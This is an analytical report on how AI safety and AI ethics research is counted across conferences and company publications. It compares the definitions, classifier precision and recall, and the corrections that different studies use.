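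Much of that increase came from a higher acceptance rate. Submissions rose by 21 percent, from 812 to 985, while the acceptance rate rose from 26.8 to 33 percent. At the 2025 rate, the conference would have accepted about 264 papers in 2026. More submissions account for about 46 of the 107 additional papers, and the higher rate for the other 61.

FAccT accepted 325 papers in 2026, which its programme chairs credit to the quality of the submissions and a new procedure called revise and resubmit. In earlier years, reviewers had to accept or reject a paper more or less as it stood. This time they accepted 109 papers in the first round, allowed about three and a half weeks for revisions to another 304, and then accepted 216 of those. Some of the 216 would probably have been rejected under the old rules, even though the research would have been the same.

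Submissions are a better guide than accepted papers to how much people want to publish at a venue. FAccT received 725 submissions in 2024, 36 percent more than in 2022, while the number of accepted papers grew by about 86 percent. However, authors can resubmit a rejected paper the following year, so the same paper may be counted twice.

Short entries cause a smaller problem. Two of the 17 papers in the first proceedings are one page long, as are three of the 41 from 2019. One of those three, by Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, is about the health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. The full study appeared in *Science* later that year. A venue count gives the one-page entry the same weight as a full paper, and a count limited to conferences misses the *Science* article.

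### Two totals for the same conference

Roytburg and Miller list 583 AIES papers for 2020 to 2025, while Silva and Oduro list 767. Roytburg and Miller have more FAccT papers, with 890 to Silva and Oduro's 835.

The FAccT counts differ because Roytburg and Miller included workshops, demonstrations and tutorials if they appeared in the proceedings, while Silva and Oduro kept only main-track papers. There can be a fair number of these extra items. The conference, then called FAT*, held 14 tutorials in 2020, according to its programme.

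The same rule should have given Roytburg and Miller more AIES papers too. They probably have fewer because their data lack the 2025 conference. They took their records from a copy of the dblp bibliography dated 11 October 2025, which may not yet have included that year's AIES papers. Silva and Oduro count 529 AIES papers from 2020 to 2024, 54 fewer than Roytburg and Miller's 583. This difference supports the explanation because it is close to Roytburg and Miller's surplus of 55 at FAccT. However, they mention only NeurIPS and ICML as missing for 2025, so this remains an inference.

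If it is right, their ethics count leaves out the largest AIES conference so far. About 92 percent of the AIES papers they collected passed their filters. At that rate, the 238 papers from 2025 would have added almost 220 to their final set, most of them presumably on ethics. Ethics-only papers would then have clearly outnumbered safety-only papers instead of nearly tying with them, though adding the missing NeurIPS and ICML papers might have changed that.

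### Most ethics papers appear elsewhere

Silva and Oduro's labels make it possible to estimate how well venue counting works. They found that 65.8 percent of their 4,226 ethics papers appeared at mainstream venues. The other 1,445 or so appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 1,708 papers in all.

| | At the three ethics venues | At the seven mainstream venues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
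| Ethics papers | about 1,445 | about 2,781 | 4,226 |
| All other papers | about 263 | about 64,801 | 65,064 |
| Total | 1,708 | 67,582 | 69,290 |

If we treat Silva and Oduro's labels as correct, counting every paper at the three ethics venues as an ethics paper gives a precision of about 85 percent and a recall of only 34 percent. These venues hold 2.5 percent of the papers in the corpus, so counting by venue alone would put the ethics share at less than half of the 6.1 percent that Silva and Oduro found.

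The precision is good for such a crude method. Some of the papers that don't fit are on safety, and others are on technical subjects close to ethics. "Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers", from the 2019 conference, sounds like ordinary machine learning. The 2020 programme included a paper on explaining errors in retail sales forecasts, which would probably count as reliability under Silva and Oduro's rules.

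How often researchers agree on a paper's classification also varies widely by venue. When Silva and Oduro compared their study with Roytburg and Miller's, the two agreed on 96.6 percent of FAccT papers and 95.3 percent of AIES papers, but only 37.3 percent of NeurIPS papers.

The low recall is a bigger problem, and it has been getting worse. Silva and Oduro report that the ethics venues published 40 percent of ethics papers in 2020–2022 and 32 percent in 2023–2025. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of ethics papers in their corpus rose 3.8-fold, while the number of papers at the three ethics venues rose 3.3-fold. A venue count therefore understates the amount of ethics research and, to a lesser extent, its growth.

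The ethics conferences published more papers in 2025 than in any earlier year of the study. Their share of ethics research fell from 40 to 32 percent because ethics research at the mainstream conferences grew faster. Silva and Oduro conclude that ethics researchers did not retreat into their own venues.

Limited space may be part of the reason. FAccT rejected almost 600 submissions in 2025, and some of their authors probably tried a larger conference next. FAccT can't easily expand to take them all because it depends on volunteer reviewers. It had almost 700 reviewers in 2025 but only 640 in 2026, when it received 173 more submissions. The 2026 chairs advised their successors to start recruiting early.

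The recall of 34 percent applies only to this corpus. Silva and Oduro did not cover journals, law reviews or books, where ethics researchers also publish. Including these would have lowered the ethics conferences' share further.

### What the papers are about

Most papers in PMLR's volume for the first conference were about systems that sort or rank people, or choose what to show them. Two dealt with discrimination in online advertising and three with fairness in systems that recommend films, music or other items. Others studied predictive policing, face analysis and a screening tool for child-protection hotlines.

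By 2020 the FAT* programme was large enough for separate sessions on different approaches. Of the 69 papers listed, 18 were in sessions on fairness, 15 in sessions on auditing and assessment, and 10 in sessions on explainability. The other 26 covered subjects such as accountability, data collection, ethics and policy, and education. Session titles are only a rough guide to a paper's subject, because organisers also have to fill timetable slots. One fairness session, for example, included a paper on tools that people can use to protect themselves from harmful algorithms.

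In 2026, the authors at FAccT each named a primary focus area:

| Primary focus area | Accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

Fairness is no longer a category, so these figures can't show whether it has become more or less common since 2020. A test of whether a hiring system treats women fairly and a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice could both count as evaluations. The chairs of FAccT had already called the evaluations tag "somewhat uninformative" in 2025, when authors could choose more than one area and over half of all submissions used it.

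Silva and Oduro's topic labels are more specific, and they show that topics vary by venue. Papers at NeurIPS and ICML focus heavily on privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES are spread across governance, participation and accountability, which the machine-learning conferences rarely cover. A count limited to one kind of venue would therefore miss a lot of research, either on law and institutions or on privacy.

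Across all ten venues, technical problems receive far more attention than some of the social questions often associated with AI ethics:

- Allocative fairness, which concerns who gets things like jobs and loans, has 883 papers. Stereotyping and other representational harms have 690.
- Privacy has 949 papers, but surveillance and policing have only 27.
- There are 58 papers on labour and data work, 42 on perspectives from the Global South, 33 on environmental and societal impact and 25 on AI in the public sector.

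The mix of topics has been stable for six years, but the technology under study has changed a great deal. Among papers on race, the number dealing with language models or other generative systems rose from one in 2020 to 37 in 2025. These figures are approximate because Silva and Oduro found the papers by matching keywords.

The choice of venue also makes a large difference for research on race. FAccT alone published 79 papers with race as a central or substantial topic, compared with 30 at the four machine-learning conferences, which are more than 60 times its size. Of the 77 papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities, 43 appeared at the ethics venues, 29 at the language-processing conferences and five at the machine-learning conferences. The most common subject of these 77 papers is representational harm, such as stereotypes in generated images or bias against African American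 English. About a fifth use evidence from participants and another fifth use evidence from deployed systems, both well above the rates for ethics papers as a whole.

A count of topics can't show whether the research does any good. Silva and Oduro cite *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022), a FAccT paper. It criticises the field's roots in Western philosophy, which often treats ethical problems as speculative questions with answers that hold for everyone.

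### Safety papers at the ethics venues

Silva and Oduro found 63 safety papers at the three ethics venues over six years, 2.9 percent of all the safety papers in their study. They say safety research barely appears at these venues.

That description is misleading because the ethics venues publish only 2.5 percent of all papers in the corpus. Safety makes up 3.7 percent of their papers, slightly more than the 3.1 percent at mainstream venues. From 2020 to 2024 the gap was wider, with 2.9 percent at the ethics venues and 1.8 percent at the mainstream ones. In 2025 the mainstream venues had the higher share, at 6.4 percent compared with 5.9 percent.

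The 2025 figure for the ethics venues is based on 27 papers, so it would change noticeably if the classifier labelled a few papers differently. Even so, safety research grew at both the ethics and mainstream conferences. Ethics papers are spread less evenly across venues than safety papers, and the ethics venues publish about 14 times as many ethics papers as they would if the spread were even.

Some of the safety papers at these venues take approaches that would be unusual at a machine-learning conference. One from AIES in 2020 draws on Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss how people might control artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities. Other papers discuss safety but count as ethics. "Rethinking AI Safety", from FAccT in 2025, uses the history of road and driver safety to argue for a community-based approach. Silva and Oduro's model detected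 its safety vocabulary but classified it as ethics, so the 63 papers don't include every paper at these conferences that engages with AI safety.

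## How much the results depend on definitions and classifier errors

"Rethinking AI Safety", the FAccT paper on road and driver safety, counts as ethics in Silva and Oduro's study, but another group could reasonably have called it safety research. Groups that define the fields differently are measuring different things. Classifier errors are a separate problem because they make a count wrong by the group's own definition. Researchers can correct a count for these errors if someone has measured them, but they still have to choose a definition.

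### Seven papers under three definitions

The table applies three groups' written rules to seven invented papers, and the placements are inferences from those rules. ETO separates safety from everything else and has no ethics class. Differential privacy is a way of training a model so that nobody can tell from the trained model whether it learned from a particular person's data.

| Paper | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
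|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that makes an image classifier misread photographs | Safety | Safety | Reliability |
| A method for explaining a hospital model's predictions after the fact | Safety | Safety | Reliability |
| A study of how a language model represents facts | Probably safety | Safety | Safety |
| A measurement of gender bias in a language model | Safety | Ethics | Ethics |
| A faster way to train models with differential privacy | Not safety | Ethics | Ethics |
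| A proposal for laws to prevent loss of control over AI | Probably not safety | Safety or mixed | Safety |
| An essay on what fairness ought to mean | Not safety | Ethics | Ethics |

All three groups would probably count one paper as safety, the study of how a language model represents facts, and none would count the differential privacy paper or the fairness essay. They disagree about the other four papers. ETO would count four of the seven as safety, Roytburg and Miller three or four, and Silva and Oduro two.

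Silva and Oduro's definition is narrower than ETO's, but it includes some work that ETO's excludes. One of their safety topics is policy and governance, with 21 papers, while ETO's rules exclude most public policy research even when it discusses AI safety. Therefore, no single multiplier can convert one group's share into another's.

The groups also disagree about which kinds of papers to count. ETO accepts review papers, so it would count a survey of alignment methods as safety research. Roytburg and Miller told their model to reject surveys that add nothing new to the field, which would exclude many of the review papers that ETO accepts.

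A selection method can also exclude papers that fit the definition. Roytburg and Miller's prompt lists privacy as an ethics topic, but their printed keywords include "data privacy" and "algorithmic privacy", not "differential privacy". If an abstract on differential privacy contains none of the other keywords, the language model never receives it. The same can happen to the paper on misread photographs, since the list has "adversarial testing" but not the usual term, "adversarial examples".

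### Agreement on the same papers

Silva and Oduro compared the classes from their first screen with Roytburg and Miller's classes for the 4,317 papers they could match. Silva and Oduro listed explainability papers separately, although Roytburg and Miller treat explainability as part of safety.

| Roytburg and Miller's class | Papers | Ethics in Silva and Oduro | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
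|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

Under Roytburg and Miller's classes, this set has slightly more papers on safety (2,226, including explainability) than on ethics (2,091). Under Silva and Oduro's classes, the same set has far more papers on ethics (about 1,940) than on safety (about 680). The whole difference comes from the definitions and the classifiers' judgments.

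Most of the disagreement is about whether a paper belongs in the count. Both studies classify about 2,620 of the matched papers as safety or ethics, and they put 87 percent of these under the same subject. Cohen's kappa for that choice, calculated from the percentages in the table, is 0.68, which is substantial agreement. The two groups can usually tell safety from ethics, but they disagree about how much work on robustness, verification and explanation to count as safety.

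Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition of safety add the reliability class to it. The combined class would include 59 percent of Roytburg and Miller's safety and explainability papers, compared with 26 percent for the safety class alone. Another 30 percent would remain in general machine learning. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in conservative reinforcement learning, which makes a system cautious about actions it has little data on.

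That explanation is open to dispute. Roytburg and Miller trace the technical side of the field to five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". One is safe exploration, which means letting a system learn by trial and error without causing damage. Some papers on cautious reinforcement learning address that problem quite directly.

The matched set can't show how many relevant papers Roytburg and Miller missed, because it contains only papers they kept. Silva and Oduro's screen provides a rough check. It kept 8,374 papers on safety or ethics, and only about 2,620 of those are in the matched set. Roytburg and Miller had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, which explains part of the gap. Their keywords, which matched fewer than 6 percent of the papers at ICLR and ICML, probably explain more of it.

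### Whether safety overtook ethics in 2025

Silva and Oduro report that safety research overtook ethics research in 2025, with 1,282 papers against 1,213. Moving 35 papers from safety to ethics would reverse the order.

The topic labels make it possible to test larger changes. Research on understanding models, which is mostly interpretability with a few papers on monitoring, made up 32.5 percent of safety papers in 2025. Throughout the period, about 40 percent of ethics papers were on fairness and about 22 percent were on privacy. The altered counts in the next table are approximate because they are calculated from these percentages.

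| Change to the definitions | Safety papers, 2025 | Ethics papers, 2025 | Larger subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,282 | 1,213 | Safety, by 69 |
| Leave out interpretability and monitoring | 865 | 1,213 | Ethics, by 348 |
| Leave out privacy and surveillance | 1,282 | 946 | Safety, by 336 |
| Leave out both groups | 865 | 946 | Ethics, by 81 |
| Count fairness as safety | 1,767 | 728 | Safety, by 1,039 |

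There is an argument for each of these changes. Many researchers do interpretability work out of scientific curiosity. Much of the privacy research at machine-learning conferences is technical work on protecting data, which some people would classify as security. Counting fairness as safety is close to what ETO does, though ETO would leave out purely theoretical work.

Safety's lead is much larger at the seven mainstream conferences, where Silva and Oduro found 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. But if interpretability and monitoring make up the same 32.5 percent of safety papers there, removing them leaves about 847, only about 11 more than the ethics total.

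Classifier errors could also reverse the order across all ten venues. Safety leads ethics by 69 papers, or 5.4 percent of the safety total. The lead would disappear if the fraction of wrongly included papers were about five and a half percentage points higher for safety than for ethics. Silva and Oduro can't rule out a difference that large, because the rating used to decide whether a paper stays in the count is their least reliable label.

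The rise of safety research is a much firmer result. In 2020, interpretability and related work made up 55.9 percent of the 34 safety papers, so removing it leaves about 15 papers, or 0.2 percent of the corpus. Removing it in 2025 leaves 865 papers, or 4.3 percent. Without this work, the share of safety papers rises about 20-fold, more than the 13-fold rise that Silva and Oduro report. The share also rises under ETO's broad definition, but much more slowly.

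The ethics share should also stay stable over time under most changes in definition. Fairness and privacy each kept roughly the same proportion of ethics research, so removing either would lower every year's share by a similar fraction without changing the trend.

Safety may have moved further ahead of ethics in 2026, when its share of papers at ICLR and ICML reached 8.3 percent, but the AI Safety Research Tracker includes no yearly figures for ethics.

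### Why the broader definition gives the smaller share

The best-known estimates seem to be the wrong way round. ETO uses a broad definition and finds that 2 to 3 percent of AI research is about safety. Silva and Oduro and the tracker use a narrow one and find 6 to 8 percent at leading conferences. Much of the difference comes from the years they cover, as these figures show:

| Source | Definition | Papers covered | Years | Safety share |
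|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Broad | English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | about 3% |
| Tracker | Frontier | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 2019–2024 | 1.9% |
| Silva and Oduro | Frontier | Ten conferences | 2020–2024 | 1.8% |
| Silva and Oduro | Frontier | Ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
| Tracker | Frontier | ICLR and ICML | 2026 | 8.3% |

The multi-year shares are calculated from the published counts. For roughly the same years, ETO's broad definition gives the larger share. The 6 to 8 percent figures are for 2025 and 2026, after safety research at the conferences had grown several-fold, and ETO has published no results for those years.

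The share still depends heavily on which set of papers is studied. Silva and Oduro found 900 safety papers and roughly 1,290 fairness papers from 2020 to 2024 at the ten conferences they studied. Counting both as safety, which is closer to ETO's definition, gives a share of about 4.5 percent. Adding research on robustness and explanation would raise it further. A definition like ETO's would therefore give a considerably higher share at these conferences than the 3 percent ETO finds across all AI research.

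The applied research in ETO's total is probably the main reason. ETO counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine. If none of them were about safety, leaving them out would raise ETO's safety share from about 3.0 to 3.4 percent, and medicine is only one of the fields where AI is applied.

The leading conferences also publish too few papers to have much effect on ETO's figure. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences accepted 49,130 papers from 2020 to 2024, less than 3 percent of the roughly 1.85 million AI articles that ETO's data imply for 2019–2024. ETO's total averages more than 300,000 articles a year, so all 1,282 safety papers from 2025 would be about 0.4 percent of an average year's articles. Safety could therefore become a major subject at NeurIPS while its share of all AI research barely changed.

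### Correcting a share for wrong and missed papers

The number of correctly selected papers equals the number selected times precision, and also the number of relevant papers times recall. This is why the reported share is the true share times recall divided by precision, and rearranging gives a correction:

true share = selected share × precision / recall

ETO's classifier has a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall of 79.8 percent. If the classifier selects 2 percent of papers, the share corrected for these errors is 2 × 0.731 / 0.798, or 1.8 percent. The same correction lowers the share for 2019–2024 from about 3 percent to about 2.7 percent. ETO publishes no corrected share, so these corrections and those below are calculations from its numbers.

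The correction is small because precision and recall are nearly equal, but it grows quickly as precision falls. If precision were 50 percent and recall stayed the same, a selected share of 2 percent would be corrected to 1.25 percent.

The published scores also come from a fairly small test. ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles and used 15 percent of the data for validation, so the validation set probably had about 420 articles, including about 130 on safety. With so few safety articles, chance alone could shift precision and recall by roughly seven percentage points either way.

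### Why ETO's published precision may not apply

A classifier's precision depends on how common relevant papers are in the collection used to measure it. About 31 percent of ETO's labelled validation articles were on safety, compared with perhaps 2 or 3 percent of all AI articles. The published scores imply that the classifier correctly excludes about 87 percent of articles that are not on safety (its specificity).

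The next table shows what would happen if the classifier had the same recall and specificity on ordinary AI articles and 2 percent of those articles were about safety.

| Per 1,000 articles | Validation set | Ordinary AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| On safety | 309 | 20 |
| Correctly selected | 247 | 16 |
| Wrongly selected | 91 | 129 |
| Total selected | 338 | 145 |
| Precision | 73% | 11% |

The error rate on ordinary articles can't be that high. If it were, the estimate would be almost worthless, since only about one selected article in nine would be on safety. The classifier would also have selected 14.5 percent of all AI articles, whereas ETO's published share is only 2 or 3 percent. Even if every selected article were wrong, the error rate on ordinary articles could not be much above 3 percent.

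Ordinary articles must therefore be much easier for the classifier to reject than those in the validation set, many of which ETO's staff picked because they looked relevant. The true precision could be above or below 73 percent, and it's impossible to tell which from the published scores.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They often use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which relies on specificity instead of precision. It starts from the fact that the selected papers consist of relevant papers that the classifier found and irrelevant papers that it failed to reject:

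selected share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (selected share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With a selected share of 2 percent, a recall of 79.8 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent, the true share is 0.015 / 0.793, or 1.9 percent. The next table gives results for other values.

| Specificity | True share if 2% selected | Precision if 2% selected | True share if 3% selected | Precision if 3% selected |
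|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 100% |
| 99.5% | 1.9% | 75% | 3.2% | 84% |
| 99.0% | 1.3% | 51% | 2.5% | 68% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% | 25% | 1.9% | 51% |

If specificity is 99.0 percent rather than 99.5, the true share is 1.3 percent rather than 1.9, about a third lower. In a collection of 1.85 million articles, that difference means about 9,000 more wrongly selected articles, while ETO's data imply a total of only about 56,000 safety articles for 2019–2024.

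ETO's staff could test precision better with fairly little work. If they read 400 articles chosen at random from those the classifier had selected, they would know its precision to within about five percentage points. Recall is harder to measure. If 2 percent of articles were on safety and the classifier found 80 percent of them, only about four in every 1,000 rejected articles would be on safety, so the staff would have to read thousands of rejected articles to find enough of the missed ones. ETO's documentation doesn't describe a test of either kind.

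The result would still depend on who did the reading, since CSET's own labellers often disagreed. A reader who applied the definition slightly more strictly would find a lower precision for the same classifier.

### What errors do to the trend

If a classifier wrongly selects a constant share of unrelated papers, growth looks slower than it is. Suppose safety's true share of papers doubles from 1 to 2 percent, while the classifier keeps a recall of 80 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. The share it selects rises from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, an increase of less than half, because the share selected wrongly hardly changes.

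False positives inflate a count most, proportionally, when the subject is rare. In Silva and Oduro's data, a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent would account for about 14 of the 34 safety papers in 2020 but about 38 of the 1,282 in 2025. Without them, safety's share would have risen about 21-fold instead of 13-fold. Missed papers and changes in the error rate could have the opposite effect.

A changing error rate is the more serious threat to the trend. If researchers began to describe ordinary work as safety research because the subject had become popular, a classifier that reads only abstracts could select more papers by mistake each year. But this is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because more than nine in ten of the safety papers selected in 2025 would have to be mistakes for the true share to have stayed at 0.5 percent.

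### Published tests of language models as classifiers

Aiken and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two subjects other than safety. The model summarized each article in one sentence from its title and abstract, then used the summary to decide whether the article was about developing large language models, designing and making chips, or neither. They compared the model's answers with their own labels on a random sample. They also tested a cybersecurity classifier they had trained on the subject tags of preprints.

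| Subject | Method | Precision | Recall | Articles selected | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing large language models | Prompted language model | 88% | 100% | 58,764 | about 51,700 |
| Chip design and fabrication | Prompted language model | 86% | 73% | 1,198,381 | about 1.41 million |
| Cybersecurity | Trained classifier | 80% | 75% | 507,828 | about 542,000 |

The last column applies the precision and recall formula to the published figures. The same language model would overcount research on language models by about 14 percent and undercount research on chips by about 15 percent, so its error on one subject is a poor guide to its error on another. Safety may well be harder to classify than either, because people disagree more about what belongs in it. ETO uses this method for language models and chips but still uses its older trained classifier for safety.

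Roytburg and Miller also ran a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on their hand-labelled examples and report that it classified all but one correctly. But the test was easy. The relevant papers came from surveys of the two fields and the unrelated ones came from NeurIPS as a whole, so few of the examples would have been borderline.

The test was also too small to measure specificity precisely. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. Even with no errors on Roytburg and Miller's 75 unrelated papers, the true error rate could be as high as about 4 percent. To show that specificity was at least 99.5 percent, they would need to test about 600 unrelated papers and find no errors.

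This matters less for Roytburg and Miller than for the other groups, because their keywords removed most irrelevant papers before the model checked the rest. The model accepted slightly more than half of those it checked. Silva and Oduro, like the makers of the tracker, gave their models every paper, and nearly all of those papers were on other subjects, so their results depend much more on high specificity.

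With labels from Gemma, their second model, Silva and Oduro's screen would have kept 12.5 percent of the corpus instead of 12.1 percent, which gives some reassurance about the size of their first selection. But both models were given the same prompt and only titles and abstracts. If the prompt described a class badly, or an abstract misrepresented its paper, both could make the same mistake.

### Agreement between the studies

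The tracker's safety shares for 2023 to 2025 almost match Silva and Oduro's, but this is weak confirmation because the two groups used nearly identical classes and models from the same company. They also classified many of the same papers. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR supply 59 percent of Silva and Oduro's corpus, and the tracker covers those conferences in the same years.

The match also depends on how strictly each group decided which papers counted as safety research. Silva and Oduro's first screen put safety at 4.6 percent of papers for 2020–2025, and their second reading lowered this to 3.1 percent, close to the 3.2 percent from the tracker's counts for the same years. The tracker's makers scored how central safety was to each paper on a seven-point rubric, but they don't report removing papers with low scores. Without the second reading, Silva and Oduro's share would have been more than 40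 percent higher than the tracker's.

Similar shares can come from largely different papers. Roytburg and Miller's safety share is 3.4 percent if it includes mixed papers, close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1 percent. But Silva and Oduro's screen put only 26 percent of the matched safety and explainability papers in its safety class. Roytburg and Miller included many papers on robustness and explanation that Silva and Oduro excluded, but their keywords missed papers that Silva and Oduro found, so the totals happened to be similar.

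Comparing labels paper by paper would be more informative than comparing shares. The tracker's labels are already public, and Silva and Oduro plan to release theirs once their paper is accepted. It would be even better to have several people label a random sample of conference papers under one written definition, without seeing the models' answers. The sample would have to include papers that the models rejected. None of these three groups has published such a test.

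## What a share of papers shows about research priorities

Even a count without labelling errors covers only the papers in its corpus. People who quote these shares usually want to know something broader, such as how much effort goes into AI safety, or whether one kind of research is displacing another. To answer such questions from a share of papers, they have to assume that the work outside the corpus resembles the work in it and that papers are a fair measure of effort.

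### Work outside the counts

Much AI safety research never reaches a journal or a conference. Researchers post results on discussion sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and companies put reports and blog posts on their own websites. The main count in the AI Safety Research Tracker excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, though its makers say these are a large part of safety work. Silva and Oduro leave out the same kinds of work, as well as journal articles. ETO includes preprints but misses anything that exists only on a forum or a company's website.

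A large database can lack all of a company's papers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, one of the five sources of ETO's database, so they collected them from the company's website. ETO may still have some of these papers, because it also takes preprints directly from the repository.

Companies also keep some of their research private. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), give several reasons. A safety method may also make a model more capable, so publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments. A paper on a defence can teach attackers how to get past it. Sometimes the staff don't want to write a paper. Delaney and colleagues see little problem with publishing interpretability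 research, but think some research on resisting attacks is better kept private. Interpretability may therefore look more important in the published record than it is inside the companies.

Unpublished research is missing from the total count of papers as well as from the safety count. Suppose a company carries out 100 projects, 20 of them on safety. It publishes 15 of the safety projects but only 30 of the other 80, because rivals could copy the rest. A third of its papers would be on safety, although safety is only a fifth of its work. Strauss and colleagues found signs that leading companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may have held papers back for competitive reasons. If companies hold back capability research more than safety research, the safety share of their papers will rise even if they do no more safety work.

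### What AI companies publish

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure the safety share at three companies from what they put online:

| Company | Where the publications came from | Number | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company blog | 59 | 2016–2025 |
| Anthropic | Company blog | 86 | 2021–2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Index of publications | 233 | from 2023 |

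The language model Gemini 3 Flash used only each item's title to estimate the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve for each company, which gives a share that changes over time instead of a single percentage.

The curves rose for OpenAI and, slightly, for Google DeepMind. Much of Google DeepMind's output was on applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's curve fell, which surprised Finke most, because people in AI safety generally think Anthropic gives safety more weight than any other company does. Finke suggested that someone who looked only at current publications might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

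Finke had serious doubts about what these curves mean. A paper in DeepMind's index is not equivalent to a post on the front page of a company's website, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for its blog than Anthropic does. Anthropic's decline could also be due only to its product teams publishing more. In a cross-post of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke added that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, and described the study as an accurate measurement of something dubiously connected to the question of interest.

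The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year. If half of a year's posts were on safety, a 90 percent confidence interval based on that year alone would extend about 20 percentage points either way. Fitting a smooth curve narrows the interval by using data from neighbouring years, but small changes would still be hard to detect.

One reader of the cross-post pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which Finke had not included. If Anthropic moved its safety posts there over time, this could account for much of the decline. Finke planned to add the site in a second version. Another reader argued that the important question is what fraction of the work on leading language models is about safety, and that public data can't answer it, however much is collected, because companies publish so little of that work.

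The earlier IAPS study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, avoided that problem by counting only safety papers. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites and the main preprint repository for papers from the same three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. They included technical research that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They first reported 61 papers, but an error in the search code had excluded almost a quarter of the eligible papers, and the corrected total was 80.

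| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies gain from each topic. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people, so companies have commercial reasons to fund it. They expected slow progress on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design unless governments, charities or universities supported the work. Their figures show how these companies' safety research was divided among topics from 2022 to 2024, but not what share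 of the companies' total research was on safety.

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and a language model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. After they adjusted for authorship, the share was 16 percent at the companies and 12 percent at the universities. Both are much higher than ETO's 2 percent, partly because their definition includes reliability and policy research and their total includes only generative AI. They also counted every research post from OpenAI and Anthropic as generative AI, without a keyword test, so the company and university papers are not quite comparable.

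### Which field loses more

A count that leaves out company research probably understates AI safety more than AI ethics. Strauss and colleagues found that almost only academics now study ethics and bias. Academics have good reason to publish in journals and at conferences, while safety researchers more often work at companies or small organisations, where a blog post may be enough.

Leaving out journals, law reviews and books, as Silva and Oduro's count does, excludes more ethics work than safety work. The balance between the fields therefore depends on the corpus. ETO covers many journals but no forum posts, so it mainly misses safety work. A count limited to conferences misses work in both fields, but nobody has measured both gaps, so either could be larger.

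Some studies of harm to users would be missing from even a larger corpus because ethics researchers could not get the data to carry them out. Companies hold the records of how people use their systems and what goes wrong. Strauss and colleagues argue that these records can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which companies don't want to publicize. Outside researchers have to work from press reports of incidents and a few collections of chat logs.

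### Who is behind the conference papers

The tracker's makers also looked at which organisations and funders were connected to the safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched the first page and acknowledgements of each paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, a thank-you or just a mention.

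Full text was available for about 2,300 papers, and about 600 of these, or 26 percent, had a verified link to a listed organisation. This share is a lower bound, because the search could have missed a credit deep in an appendix or an organisation that was not on the list. It is also a loose measure of the specialist safety community, since the list includes general AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

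The ranking of organisations depends on how papers are assigned to them. When the tracker's makers assigned each paper to the organisation that seemed to have led it, the top three were MATS (a fellowship programme for safety researchers) with 48 papers, the Canadian AI institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When they counted every paper with an affiliated author, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Company researchers evidently contribute to many papers that other people lead. Mila's position is doubtful because the classifier named Mila as the lead more readily than it named companies.

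Among funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, only about 5 percent of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

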